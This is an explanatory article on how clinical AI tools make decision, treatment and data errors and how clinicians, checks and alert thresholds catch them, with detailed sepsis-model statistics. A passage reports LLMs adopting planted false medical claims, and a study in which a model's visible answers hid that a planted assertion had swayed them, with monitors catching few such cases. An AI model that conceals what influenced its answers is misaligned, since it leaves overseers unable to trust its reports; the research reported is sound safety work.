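# Errors in decisions, treatment and data caused by clinical AI, and how people correct them

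## Kinds of clinical AI error and kinds of human check

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform or carry out patient care. Hospitals and clinics use it to estimate risk, read scans, suggest treatment, guide operations and write notes. It makes errors in all of these jobs, and health services mostly rely on clinicians to notice them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician in this role the "final filter". Instead of producing diagnoses and messages from scratch, clinicians increasingly read what AI has produced and accept, reject or revise it. This depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, and AHRQ points out that they do not always do so.

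Clinical AI includes several kinds of system. A risk score estimates the chance that a patient has or will develop a condition. A sepsis score, for example, checks the patient's electronic record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raises an alert when the estimate crosses a threshold. An image reader marks or classifies findings in a picture, such as a possible tumour on a mammogram. An LLM adviser uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents. The clinician submits the notes of a visit and gets back written suggestions about diagnosis and treatment. An ambient scribe records the consultation and drafts the clinical note. Surgical guidance software shows surgeons where an instrument is relative to the patient's anatomy, for instance as they put a screw into a vertebra. Software that gives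 clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient is known generally as clinical decision support, and some of it is much older than machine learning.

### Decision, treatment and data errors

A decision error is a wrong diagnosis, risk estimate or urgency category, such as a low sepsis score for a patient with sepsis. A treatment error is a wrong therapy, dose, care plan or piece of procedural guidance, such as an adult dose for a toddler. A data error is wrong, missing or misattributed patient information that an AI system reads or writes.

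All three kinds of error occurred at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care facilities in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Penda built an LLM adviser into its electronic record, using a model from OpenAI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the adviser between July and September 2024. In one data error, the model expanded "FGC", the clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". In one decision error, it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is normal in a city about 1,800 metres above sea level. Treatment errors were the most common of the potentially harmful errors, with 54 outputs recommending an inappropriate medicine and 6 an incorrect or unsafe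 dose.

One type of error easily leads to another. The Kenyan panel also found an output stating that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinician's note did not mention hydration. This is a hallucination, meaning content with no basis in the source material. If the clinician pastes the sentence into the record, any person or software that reads it later will be working from false information. A triage tool may then rate the patient as less urgent (a decision error), and the next care plan may leave out fluids (a treatment error). A decision error can also become a data error, since a wrong diagnosis on the patient's problem list becomes input for every system that reads the list. A reviewer who corrects only the care plan leaves the false entry in the record, where it can cause more errors.

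### The chain from input to patient

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) traces the path from a flaw to an injury in five stages, and at each stage someone can step in. The table follows an invented patient, who has a chest infection and is allergic to penicillin, through a simplified version of that chain.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
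| Input | The record does not mention the allergy | Ask the patient and correct the record |
| AI output | The LLM adviser recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin | Test the system locally before use; restrict it where it performs badly |
| Clinician's response | The clinician reads the advice | Check it against the patient and the guideline, then accept or override it |
| Action | The prescription goes to the pharmacy | Ask about allergies again before the first dose |
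| Patient | The patient takes the drug and develops a rash | Stop the drug, treat the reaction, fix the record, report the incident |

A clinician overrides an AI output by rejecting or changing it. Most people think of overrides when they speak of a "human in the loop", but an override is one of five checks. Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that real events can skip a stage, loop back or branch, and nobody has yet tested their scheme of controls prospectively.

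Clinicians cannot detect some faults from individual cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score supplied with a widely used electronic record, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, explains that clinicians had not reported the problem because they see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge how a score performs across a population. To judge that, someone has to collect results from many patients.

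### Errors that do no harm, and harm without error

An error in an AI output does not always injure a patient. The Kenyan panel judged 115 of the 1,469 sets of advice (7.8%) potentially harmful, 37 of them seriously so. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and they did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from any of it.

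Probably not all of those 48 cases were successful checks. Clinicians made no changes in response to the adviser in 62% of all visits, so some may have ignored harmful advice for the same reason that they ignored good advice. The panel also found safety concerns in 547 of the notes that clinicians had written even before they consulted the model, and it credited the model's advice with mitigating an existing risk in 118 visits.

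A later randomised trial in the same clinics measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers (licensed practitioners who are not physicians) to work with or without the LLM adviser, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment. Independent reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Deaths and hospital admissions are also rare in primary care, so the result can't be assumed to hold in an intensive care unit.

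Correct output can also hurt people. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give the example of an alert threshold that finds more true cases but refers more patients than specialists can see, so everyone waits longer. Incident reports mix all of these outcomes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and 4% a near miss. These percentages are not injury rates, because no one knows how many times clinicians used the devices without incident.

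### Degrees of human involvement

How much a person can catch depends partly on where the work puts them. From most human involvement to least:

1. The person decides alone. A dentist reads an X-ray without software.
2. AI gives a second opinion. The clinician settles on a view, then sees the AI output and may change their mind.
3. AI advises first. The clinician sees the output before forming a view.
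4. The person approves a draft. An ambient scribe writes the note, and it does not enter the record until the clinician signs it.
5. The person can only intervene afterwards. Software sends out appointment reminders or adjusts a device by itself, while someone watches the results and can stop or reverse it.
6. No clinician is involved. Software reads a photograph of the retina and reports whether the patient has diabetic eye disease.

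The second and third degrees differ only in order, and *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial that compared them, found no significant difference in clinicians' overall diagnostic scores. However, a clinician who reaches a diagnosis before seeing the machine's has an independent one to compare it with. At the fifth degree, the error may have reached the patient before anyone checks.

Even the sixth degree usually covers only one step of care. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous retinal system in 900 people with diabetes, in which no specialist read the images at the point of care. A patient with a positive result would still need a doctor for treatment.

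A system's degree of automation can vary from case to case. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of European data protection law, describes partly automated systems that make medical decisions themselves and request human input only in certain cases. A person therefore approves the decision for only some patients.

Other scales measure something slightly different. The US procedure codes known as CPT classify AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous according to the work the machine does. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* defines an assistive service as one that detects relevant data but leaves the analysis and interpretation to the physician, whose work is therefore not reduced. *Valuing diagnostic AI* gives an augmentative example, in which software measures the plaque in a cardiac scan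 and the doctor considers the measurement when making the diagnosis. The label does not specify whether the doctor looks at the scan before or after seeing the measurement. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* comes closer to the reviewer's question because it records who has the authority to decide at each level and what form the oversight takes. In robotics, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends against using any single label because it can hide who approves high-risk actions and who can override the system.

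### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough independent checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake, described with ordinary medical terms. An error of commission is a wrong action, and an error of omission is a failure to take a needed one. AHRQ's patient-safety site, PSNet, gives an excessive dose as an example of commission. Its example of omission is failing to order treatment to prevent blood clots for a joint-replacement patient.

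For someone who reviews AI output, commission more narrowly means following wrong advice, and omission means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested medical students on a simulated prescribing system and found that wrong alerts made both errors more common. Each faulty scenario contained a dangerous prescription with no alert and a safe one with a false alert. A student who prescribed the dangerous drug made an error of omission. Dropping the safe drug was an error of commission, even though it left a drug out, because the student had followed the false alert.

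The AI output itself can also contain errors of commission, where it adds a false statement, or omission, where it leaves out a fact. Among the harmful outputs in Kenya, 37 left out a critical alternative diagnosis. Such omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch because there is no wrong sentence to find.

*MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating decision support, focuses on missing alerts. It argues that clinicians treat a low score or a clean reading as positive evidence that the patient is safe, and that this becomes more dangerous as they trust the system more. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system had flagged nothing. It also describes a ward nurse who, after weeks of false sepsis alerts, dismisses each new one by reflex. This is alert fatigue, which is nearly the opposite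 of automation bias because the nurse trusts the system too little. AHRQ uses a separate term, automation complacency, for the poor monitoring that sets in when a system is usually right.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Clinicians can calculate whether to trust the absence of an alert. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

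The independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Sánchez reports, covered 38,455 hospital stays and found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Together those figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. For 1,000 such patients the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
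| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 33% (22 of 66), specificity is 83% (775 of 934), and positive predictive value is 12% (22 of 181), so a nurse who answers every alert will find sepsis about one time in eight. The absence of an alert offers little reassurance, because 44 of the 819 patients without one (5.4%) have sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

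Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 66 true alerts and 136 false ones, so about one alert in three would be right. In screening, where disease is rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even when specificity is high. Sánchez cites a Swedish mammography trial in which radiologists supported by AI had 80.5% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and that specificity implies about 15 false alarms per 1,000.

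These measures describe a system, or a system and its user together. The reviewer's own performance needs a separate measure, the detection rate, which is the share of AI errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Someone who corrects 30 of 40 wrong outputs has a detection rate of 75%. To calculate it, an evaluator must know about all 40, including the 10 that the reviewer missed, which requires an outside source of truth such as an expert panel or a biopsy. Counting overrides is easier but is a poor substitute. In the Kenyan trial, experts examined 1,000 outputs with a high-severity alert and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They judged the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

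## Checking the data that a clinical AI system reads

A clinical AI system has only the data it receives about a patient. If the record gives the wrong weight, the system does the same calculation and shows the result just as precisely as it would with the right one. Kristiansen, Kristensen and colleagues (2022), in *Erroneous data*, point out that even a perfectly trained system fails in this way. Random mistakes in training data partly cancel out over thousands of records, so a model can still do well on average, but nothing cancels a mistake in one patient's record, and that patient may get wrong advice every time the system reads it.

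### How wrong data gets in

The simplest errors are data-entry mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or the right number in the wrong unit. A blood glucose of 90 is normal in milligrams per decilitre but an extreme emergency in millimoles per litre. A value can also be accurate but belong to another patient, because a nurse swapped two blood tubes or a doctor typed a note into the wrong chart. Those values look plausible because they describe a real person.

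Medication lists go out of date, so software that checks for drug interactions may warn about a tablet that the patient stopped taking in March and miss one that another clinic started last week. Missing tests cause a different problem, because software that calculates a risk score has to substitute a value for the missing result. If it uses a normal value, a patient whose lactate (a blood marker that can rise in sepsis) nobody measured gets the same reassuring score as a patient whose lactate was normal.

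Billing codes can mislead a system that treats them as diagnoses. A clinic may enter the code for a disease to justify the test that then rules it out. False diagnoses are common even in registries with a good reputation. Kristiansen and colleagues cite a Danish diabetes registry in which 12% of patients did not have diabetes, and a Danish registry of congenital heart disease in which 36% of diagnoses were misclassified. In a study across 20 countries, 62% of people registered as having chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, did not have it.

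Correct data can also mislead an AI system if the equipment or the patients differ from those in training. Devices from different manufacturers often give results that can't be compared directly, and many instruments drift until someone recalibrates them. Training data also often under-represent some groups of patients, as TechTarget reports. The adviser in Nairobi flagged a correct, normal oxygen reading because it applied the wrong normal range for that altitude.

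LLMs can introduce further data errors because they often have to find the relevant number in free text. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) classifies the mistakes that LLMs make in medical calculations, including taking the wrong value, unit or time-point from a note. For instance, a model might calculate today's dose using last year's kidney test.

In Denmark, errors then spread automatically from one system to others, because more than 160 public health databases draw directly on patient records, and regional and national systems often store the same data. Danish clinicians correct an error by adding a later note, and the original entry stays in the record, where software can still read it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) describes how a mistaken diagnosis comes to look like confirmed history as it is copied from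 one progress note to the next. A false sentence in an AI-drafted note can start the same process.

### A weight in pounds stored as kilograms

A hypothetical patient weighs 70 kg. The ward scale shows his weight in pounds, so it reads 154, and a nurse types 154 into a field that the record stores in kilograms. A doctor orders a drug at 5 mg per kg of body weight, and the software calculates the dose.

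| | Weight used | Calculation | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 kg | 70 × 5 | 350 mg |
| As stored | 154 kg | 154 × 5 | 770 mg |

The patient would get 2.2 times the intended dose, because a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. The same entry might also keep software that lowers doses for people with weak kidneys from lowering his. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, a common way to estimate how well the kidneys clear a drug, also multiplies by weight, so in its basic form it would overstate his kidney function by the same factor.

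Suppose the hospital accepts any adult weight from 30 to 250 kg. The entry passes this range check because some adults do weigh 154 kg. The check misses the same mistake in every adult who weighs less than about 113 kg. A ceiling of 150 kg would catch this entry, but it would raise an alert for every patient who really is heavier than that and would still miss a 60 kg woman stored as 132 kg. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes the same dilemma in a children's hospital. Many of its patients had extremely low weights because of chronic illness and others were obese, so the hospital needed alerts at both extremes that would not exhaust the staff.

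Comparing the new entry with an earlier weight works much better. If the man weighed 71 kg in the spring, the entry would mean he had gained 117% in a few months. A rule that flags any change above 20% would catch it, and the ratio of about 2.2 suggests that the weight was entered in pounds instead of kilograms.

A reviewer who sees only "770 mg" has little information for spotting the error. The dose is calculated correctly for a man of 154 kg, and it won't trigger an alert if the drug's maximum single dose is 1,000 mg. A doctor at the bedside could see that the patient is nowhere near 154 kg, but a pharmacist in another building would need to see the weight, its date and the previous weight next to the dose.

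### Experiments with planted details

It is easier to study how LLMs handle wrong input than how often they receive it, because researchers can plant an error and observe the response. For a 2025 paper in *Communications Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote fictional patient scenarios that each contained one fabricated disease, symptom or test, according to Mount Sinai's press release *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. They submitted the scenarios to leading LLMs, first without guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. Without the caution, the models routinely explained the invented detail as if it were real, at rates of up to 83% according to Medical Economics (2025). One of the senior researchers said that the caution cut these errors "nearly in half".

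In a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, which was then new. By default, it adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A single warning prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

Where a falsehood appears also affects how often models accept it. In another study, Omar's group added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* recounts that one summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and that several models accepted this. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the 20 models in the study erred more often with discharge notes than with social media posts.

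*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how false claims in a prompt affect models' answers to 10,932 medical questions. Adding a false claim in support of one wrong option reduced average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. When the claim appeared to come from a guideline, discharge note or similar authority, models abandoned 69.5% of the answers they had originally got right. When it appeared to come from the patient, they abandoned 18.5%. A warning that the added context might be false lowered the failure rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models that the researchers tested with it. When the prompt included a true statement for the right option alongside false ones for all the others, accuracy stayed near its original level, at 70.5%, but models still abandoned 18.7% of their correct answers.

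The data that a clinical AI system reads can include the clinician's opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave LLMs 61 published cases with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. When the list left out the true diagnosis, models named it less often than they did without a list, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had placed in the highest category of harm, death. Some newer models barely lost accuracy. In the three models tested with prompts that described the clinician as uncertain, these prompts restored the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of good advice.

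These experiments are probably better evidence of how easily a model accepts false information than of how often ordinary data errors hurt patients, because the researchers planted the falsehoods on purpose. Medical knowledge is enough to expose an invented disease or a false treatment threshold, so a warning in the prompt can lead the model to use what it has learned. The weight error is different because medical knowledge can't reveal that this particular man weighs 70 kg. The warning's success is therefore weak evidence that it would help with mistyped values, another patient's results or an old medication list.

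### The checks in order

Staff or software check **identity** first, because every later comparison is worthless if the data belong to someone else. They match the name, date of birth and record number on each result, image and note with those of the patient. This confirms that the labels agree, but not that the blood in a tube came from the patient named on it.

**Units** are safest when the software stores a unit with every number, does the conversion itself and shows both values. A nurse who has just read 154 lb on the scale may notice the mistake if the screen shows "154 kg (340 lb)". But the software itself cannot detect that someone has picked the wrong unit from a menu, since 154 kg is a complete and valid entry.

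Plausibility checks catch more errors when they combine values. At a height of 1.75 m, a weight of 154 kg gives a body mass index of about 50, compared with 23 for the true weight, and software could reasonably prompt for a second measurement. These checks still miss any wrong value that a real patient could have, which includes most values from another patient's chart.

**Trend** checks need a correct earlier value, and a new patient has no earlier value at all. If the previous nurse made the same mistake, the two entries match and the error looks confirmed. If only the previous entry was wrong, today's correct 70 kg sets off the alert, and someone in a hurry may change it back to 154. Real changes in weight also set off the alert, such as when a child grows or treatment removes a lot of fluid. The earlier value may also be in a different system. In the children's hospital, nurses recorded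 weights in their own documentation software, so the hospital had to make sure the prescribing system received the same update.

Users should be able to see which **values are missing**. The screen can list the missing inputs, show how old the others are, and withhold the score when too few are available. But a blank doesn't show whether a test was unnecessary or forgotten, and the software won't flag missing information it wasn't designed to check for, such as a herbal remedy that nobody wrote down.

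**Confirming data with the patient** can catch errors that are consistent with the rest of the record. Open questions work best ("What do you weigh?", "Which tablets did you take yesterday?"), because people tend to agree with a figure that is read out to them. Kristiansen and colleagues want patients to have simple access to the data that an AI system uses, arguing that patients are often the only people with time to find the mistakes. They concede that not every patient will check and that many errors aren't obvious to a layperson. Unconscious patients can't answer questions, and few people know values such as their potassium level.

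Software can run several of these checks, but different kinds of software miss different errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compared a rule-based checker with six LLM reviewers on 416 logs of an AI agent looking up results and ordering drugs and tests in a simulated patient record. Each log contained one planted error. The table shows the share of errors that each method detected for six of the study's eight error types.

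| Planted error | Rule-based checker | Majority of LLM reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 0% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Value that contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |

The two methods together found 97% of all the planted errors, but false alarms limit their usefulness on a ward. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of actions contained an error, only a quarter of the warnings from the best LLM reviewer would be correct. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found a related weakness in LLMs that search clinical notes for mistakes. In most cases where a model flagged both the faulty note and its corrected version, it had located the sentence with the error in the faulty note but could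 not judge whether that sentence was correct. Both of Ghafouri's methods also treated the record as correct, so neither could have detected an error in the record itself.

### Whether human review is enough

Kristiansen and colleagues accept that human review can rule out many faulty decisions, but they do not think it is sufficient, because clinicians come to rely on the software and lose the expertise they would need to question it. The weight example suggests a simpler reason. Even an expert who is paying full attention starts from the same wrong facts as the software if both read the same record.

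In tests, LLM reviewers did better when they could see more than an AI's final answer. When Ghafouri showed them only the agent's final answer, they could not tell faulty logs from correct ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct ones. When they saw the full log and the data that the record had returned, the share of faulty logs they flagged was 75 percentage points higher than the share of correct ones. Linzmayer and Elhadad planted a bare assertion of the wrong answer in medical questions and found that 87% of GPT-5.4's visible answers did not mention it. Of those answers, 61% had adopted it. A second LLM that looked for signs of such influence caught at most 32% of the affected decisions from the visible answers, and 78% when it had guidance and could read an open model's full reasoning. Clinicians may do better or worse than these models, but no reviewer can tell a right dose from a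 wrong one if both look the same on the screen and the reviewer sees nothing else.

The best reply to Kristiansen and colleagues is that clinicians often have more information than the screen shows. They can weigh the patient again, ask about their tablets or repeat a strange blood test. Kristiansen and colleagues give no figures for how many input errors clinicians catch this way, so their argument is much stronger for a remote reviewer than for a nurse at the bedside. As an alternative, they suggest that AI should concentrate on laboratory results and images, which are generally more accurate than written notes, but a dosing tool also needs weights, allergies and medication lists. They also want automated correction of faulty data, but acknowledge that it would fix only some errors and might introduce new ones.

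After changing a dose from 770 mg to 350 mg, a doctor still has to correct the stored weight, or the next order will use 154 kg again. An EU proposal of May 2022 for a European Health Data Space included a right for patients to request corrections online when they find errors. Whoever corrects the entry also has to check the other systems that copied it, and any dose or risk score that those systems have already calculated from it.

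## Responding to risk alerts

Even with correct data, a hospital has to decide how high a patient's risk must be before software interrupts a nurse. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the US company Epic Systems supplies with its electronic record, calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each adult in the hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

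The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it sends a message to a nurse or doctor. In the two children's emergency departments covered by *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), the alert interrupted the nurse's work on screen, and clinicians then called a "sepsis huddle" about the child. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University developed, only adds an icon to the patient list, and clinicians open it when they are ready. The hospital then expects a response, which may be an examination, a recorded judgement or a treatment. An accurate score does not help if the threshold is too high for that hospital or nobody reads the message.

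### The Epic Sepsis Model before and after its revision

Epic released the original sepsis model in 2018. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an evaluation that found it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at a threshold within the range Epic suggested. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an area under the curve of 0.63, against 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. This measure is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The alert could have sped up treatment for only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%), who had a high score and had not received timely antibiotics.

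The two sets of figures differed partly because of how sepsis was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had relied on billing codes to define it, which one of the researchers called imprecise. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when it had only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

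Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The revised model did better at every site. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At thresholds set to find 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

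The University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to find 60% of its cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed a threshold of 37 to find the same share. A hospital that copies another's threshold may therefore get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

Clinicians at all four sites saw the alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, by running the revised model without showing anyone the scores. They found an area under the curve of 0.89 across 198,494 encounters, but 68% of those were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most such patients are easy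 to tell apart from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the area under the curve was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues also applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same encounters. Depending on the definition, the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the area under the curve from 0.85 to 0.94. When a hospital compares two products by their published accuracy, the difference may come from how sepsis was defined.

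### Cases found, cases missed and false alarms

Counts are easier to plan for than percentages. In the 2026 study, 4.1% of the Michigan patients had sepsis, or 41 in 1,000. The model found about 25 of them (60%), meaning that their scores crossed the threshold, and missed 16. Its specificity was 83%, so it also raised false alarms for 163 (17%) of the 959 patients without sepsis. The table gives the same calculation for the other sites and, in the first row, for the original model.

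| Per 1,000 patients | Sepsis | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, Michigan, 2018–19 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 |
| Revised model, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 |
| Revised model, Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 |
| Revised model, Emory | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 |
| Revised model, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 |
| Revised model, Mass General Brigham, threshold of 9 | 29 | 24 | 5 | 187 |

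The first row comes from a study that defined sepsis differently, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Because the threshold in the last row was low, the model missed only 5 of 29 cases at Mass General Brigham, but about nine in ten alerts would have been false.

The table overstates the model's performance in two ways. First, it leaves out patients who developed sepsis before the model could score them reliably. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the excluded patients are counted as cases without a warning, the revised model found about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory, the highest share among the four sites. Staff probably recognised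 sepsis in some of these patients without an alert, since they were ill so soon after arriving.

Second, the table counts each patient once, although the score can cross the threshold repeatedly during a stay. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 high scores to find one that came within 12 hours of sepsis. In their simulation, suppressing further alerts for eight hours after the first greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

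### Why a missing alert is harder to correct

A nurse who receives a false alarm can examine the patient, find a better explanation for the fast pulse and dismiss the alert. But nobody received an alert for the 16 missed patients at Michigan, so their treatment depended on routine observations and on someone noticing that they looked ill.

The absence of an alert is more informative with the revised model than with the original, but at Michigan it still lowered the risk of sepsis only from 4.1% to about 2%. The absence of an alert is therefore a poor reason to skip a routine sepsis check or doubt a worried nurse.

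Repeated false alarms make the true ones easier to miss. If alerts have a positive predictive value of 13% and are independent of each other, the chance that ten in a row are all false is about one in four. A nurse who has just answered ten false alerts has good reason to expect the next to be false too. At the Johns Hopkins hospitals, clinicians were less likely to evaluate a TREWS alert within three hours if their unit had received many in the previous day. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites one large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to workload.

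A hospital can require staff to answer every alert, but that takes time from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, he says hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, even when this takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions.

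Vague alerts take longer to answer. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor that flagged changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that the alerts weren't specific and that she often followed them up for nothing. Managers had suggested the sensor could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but she pointed out that those three signs change late in a stroke, after the patient has become drowsy or started to slur words. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

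### TREWS and the effect of a quick response

TREWS has a much better record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use at five hospitals, where it screened 469,419 encounters and flagged 31,591. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. Of every 1,000 patients, about 21 had sepsis. TREWS found 17 of them, missed 4, and raised about 50 false alarms. The developers reduced false alarms by correcting for other illnesses that resemble sepsis. At clinicians' request, they also made the software wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This probably delays some alerts, but it gives clinicians something definite to check.

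The main study of patient outcomes followed 6,877 people with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. It compared patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours with those whose alert had not been confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with quick confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%. This group also had less organ failure. Earlier antibiotics might explain the difference. In a related analysis, doctors ordered them a median of 1.85 hours sooner after a quick confirmation than when they dismissed the alert or left it unanswered.

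*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* overstates the outcome study by calling it a trial that showed reduced mortality. The study did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who lacked typical symptoms, who were severely ill in other ways, or who triggered the alert in the evening or at night. Such patients may do worse whatever the software does. The researchers could adjust for age and recorded severity, but not for everything a doctor saw at the bedside. A doctor who was already about to order antibiotics would also tend to confirm the alert quickly.

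Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study cannot show how many would have died without TREWS. It also leaves out the patients whom TREWS missed. In a large group of real patients, those whose alerts were confirmed quickly were more likely to survive, and they received antibiotics earlier, which makes a causal effect plausible. Johns Hopkins and some of the developers have a financial interest in the system, which is another reason to want a randomised trial.

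There is less randomised evidence. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at one centre in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show how many lives an alert saves. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts. This too is an association. The pooled studies found no clear difference in admissions to intensive care.

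### Alerts that lead straight to an order

Faster treatment helps only if the treatment suits the patient. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. The hospital's protocol then required staff to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. But Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid. He feared the fluid would end up in her lungs.

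The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on the case and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

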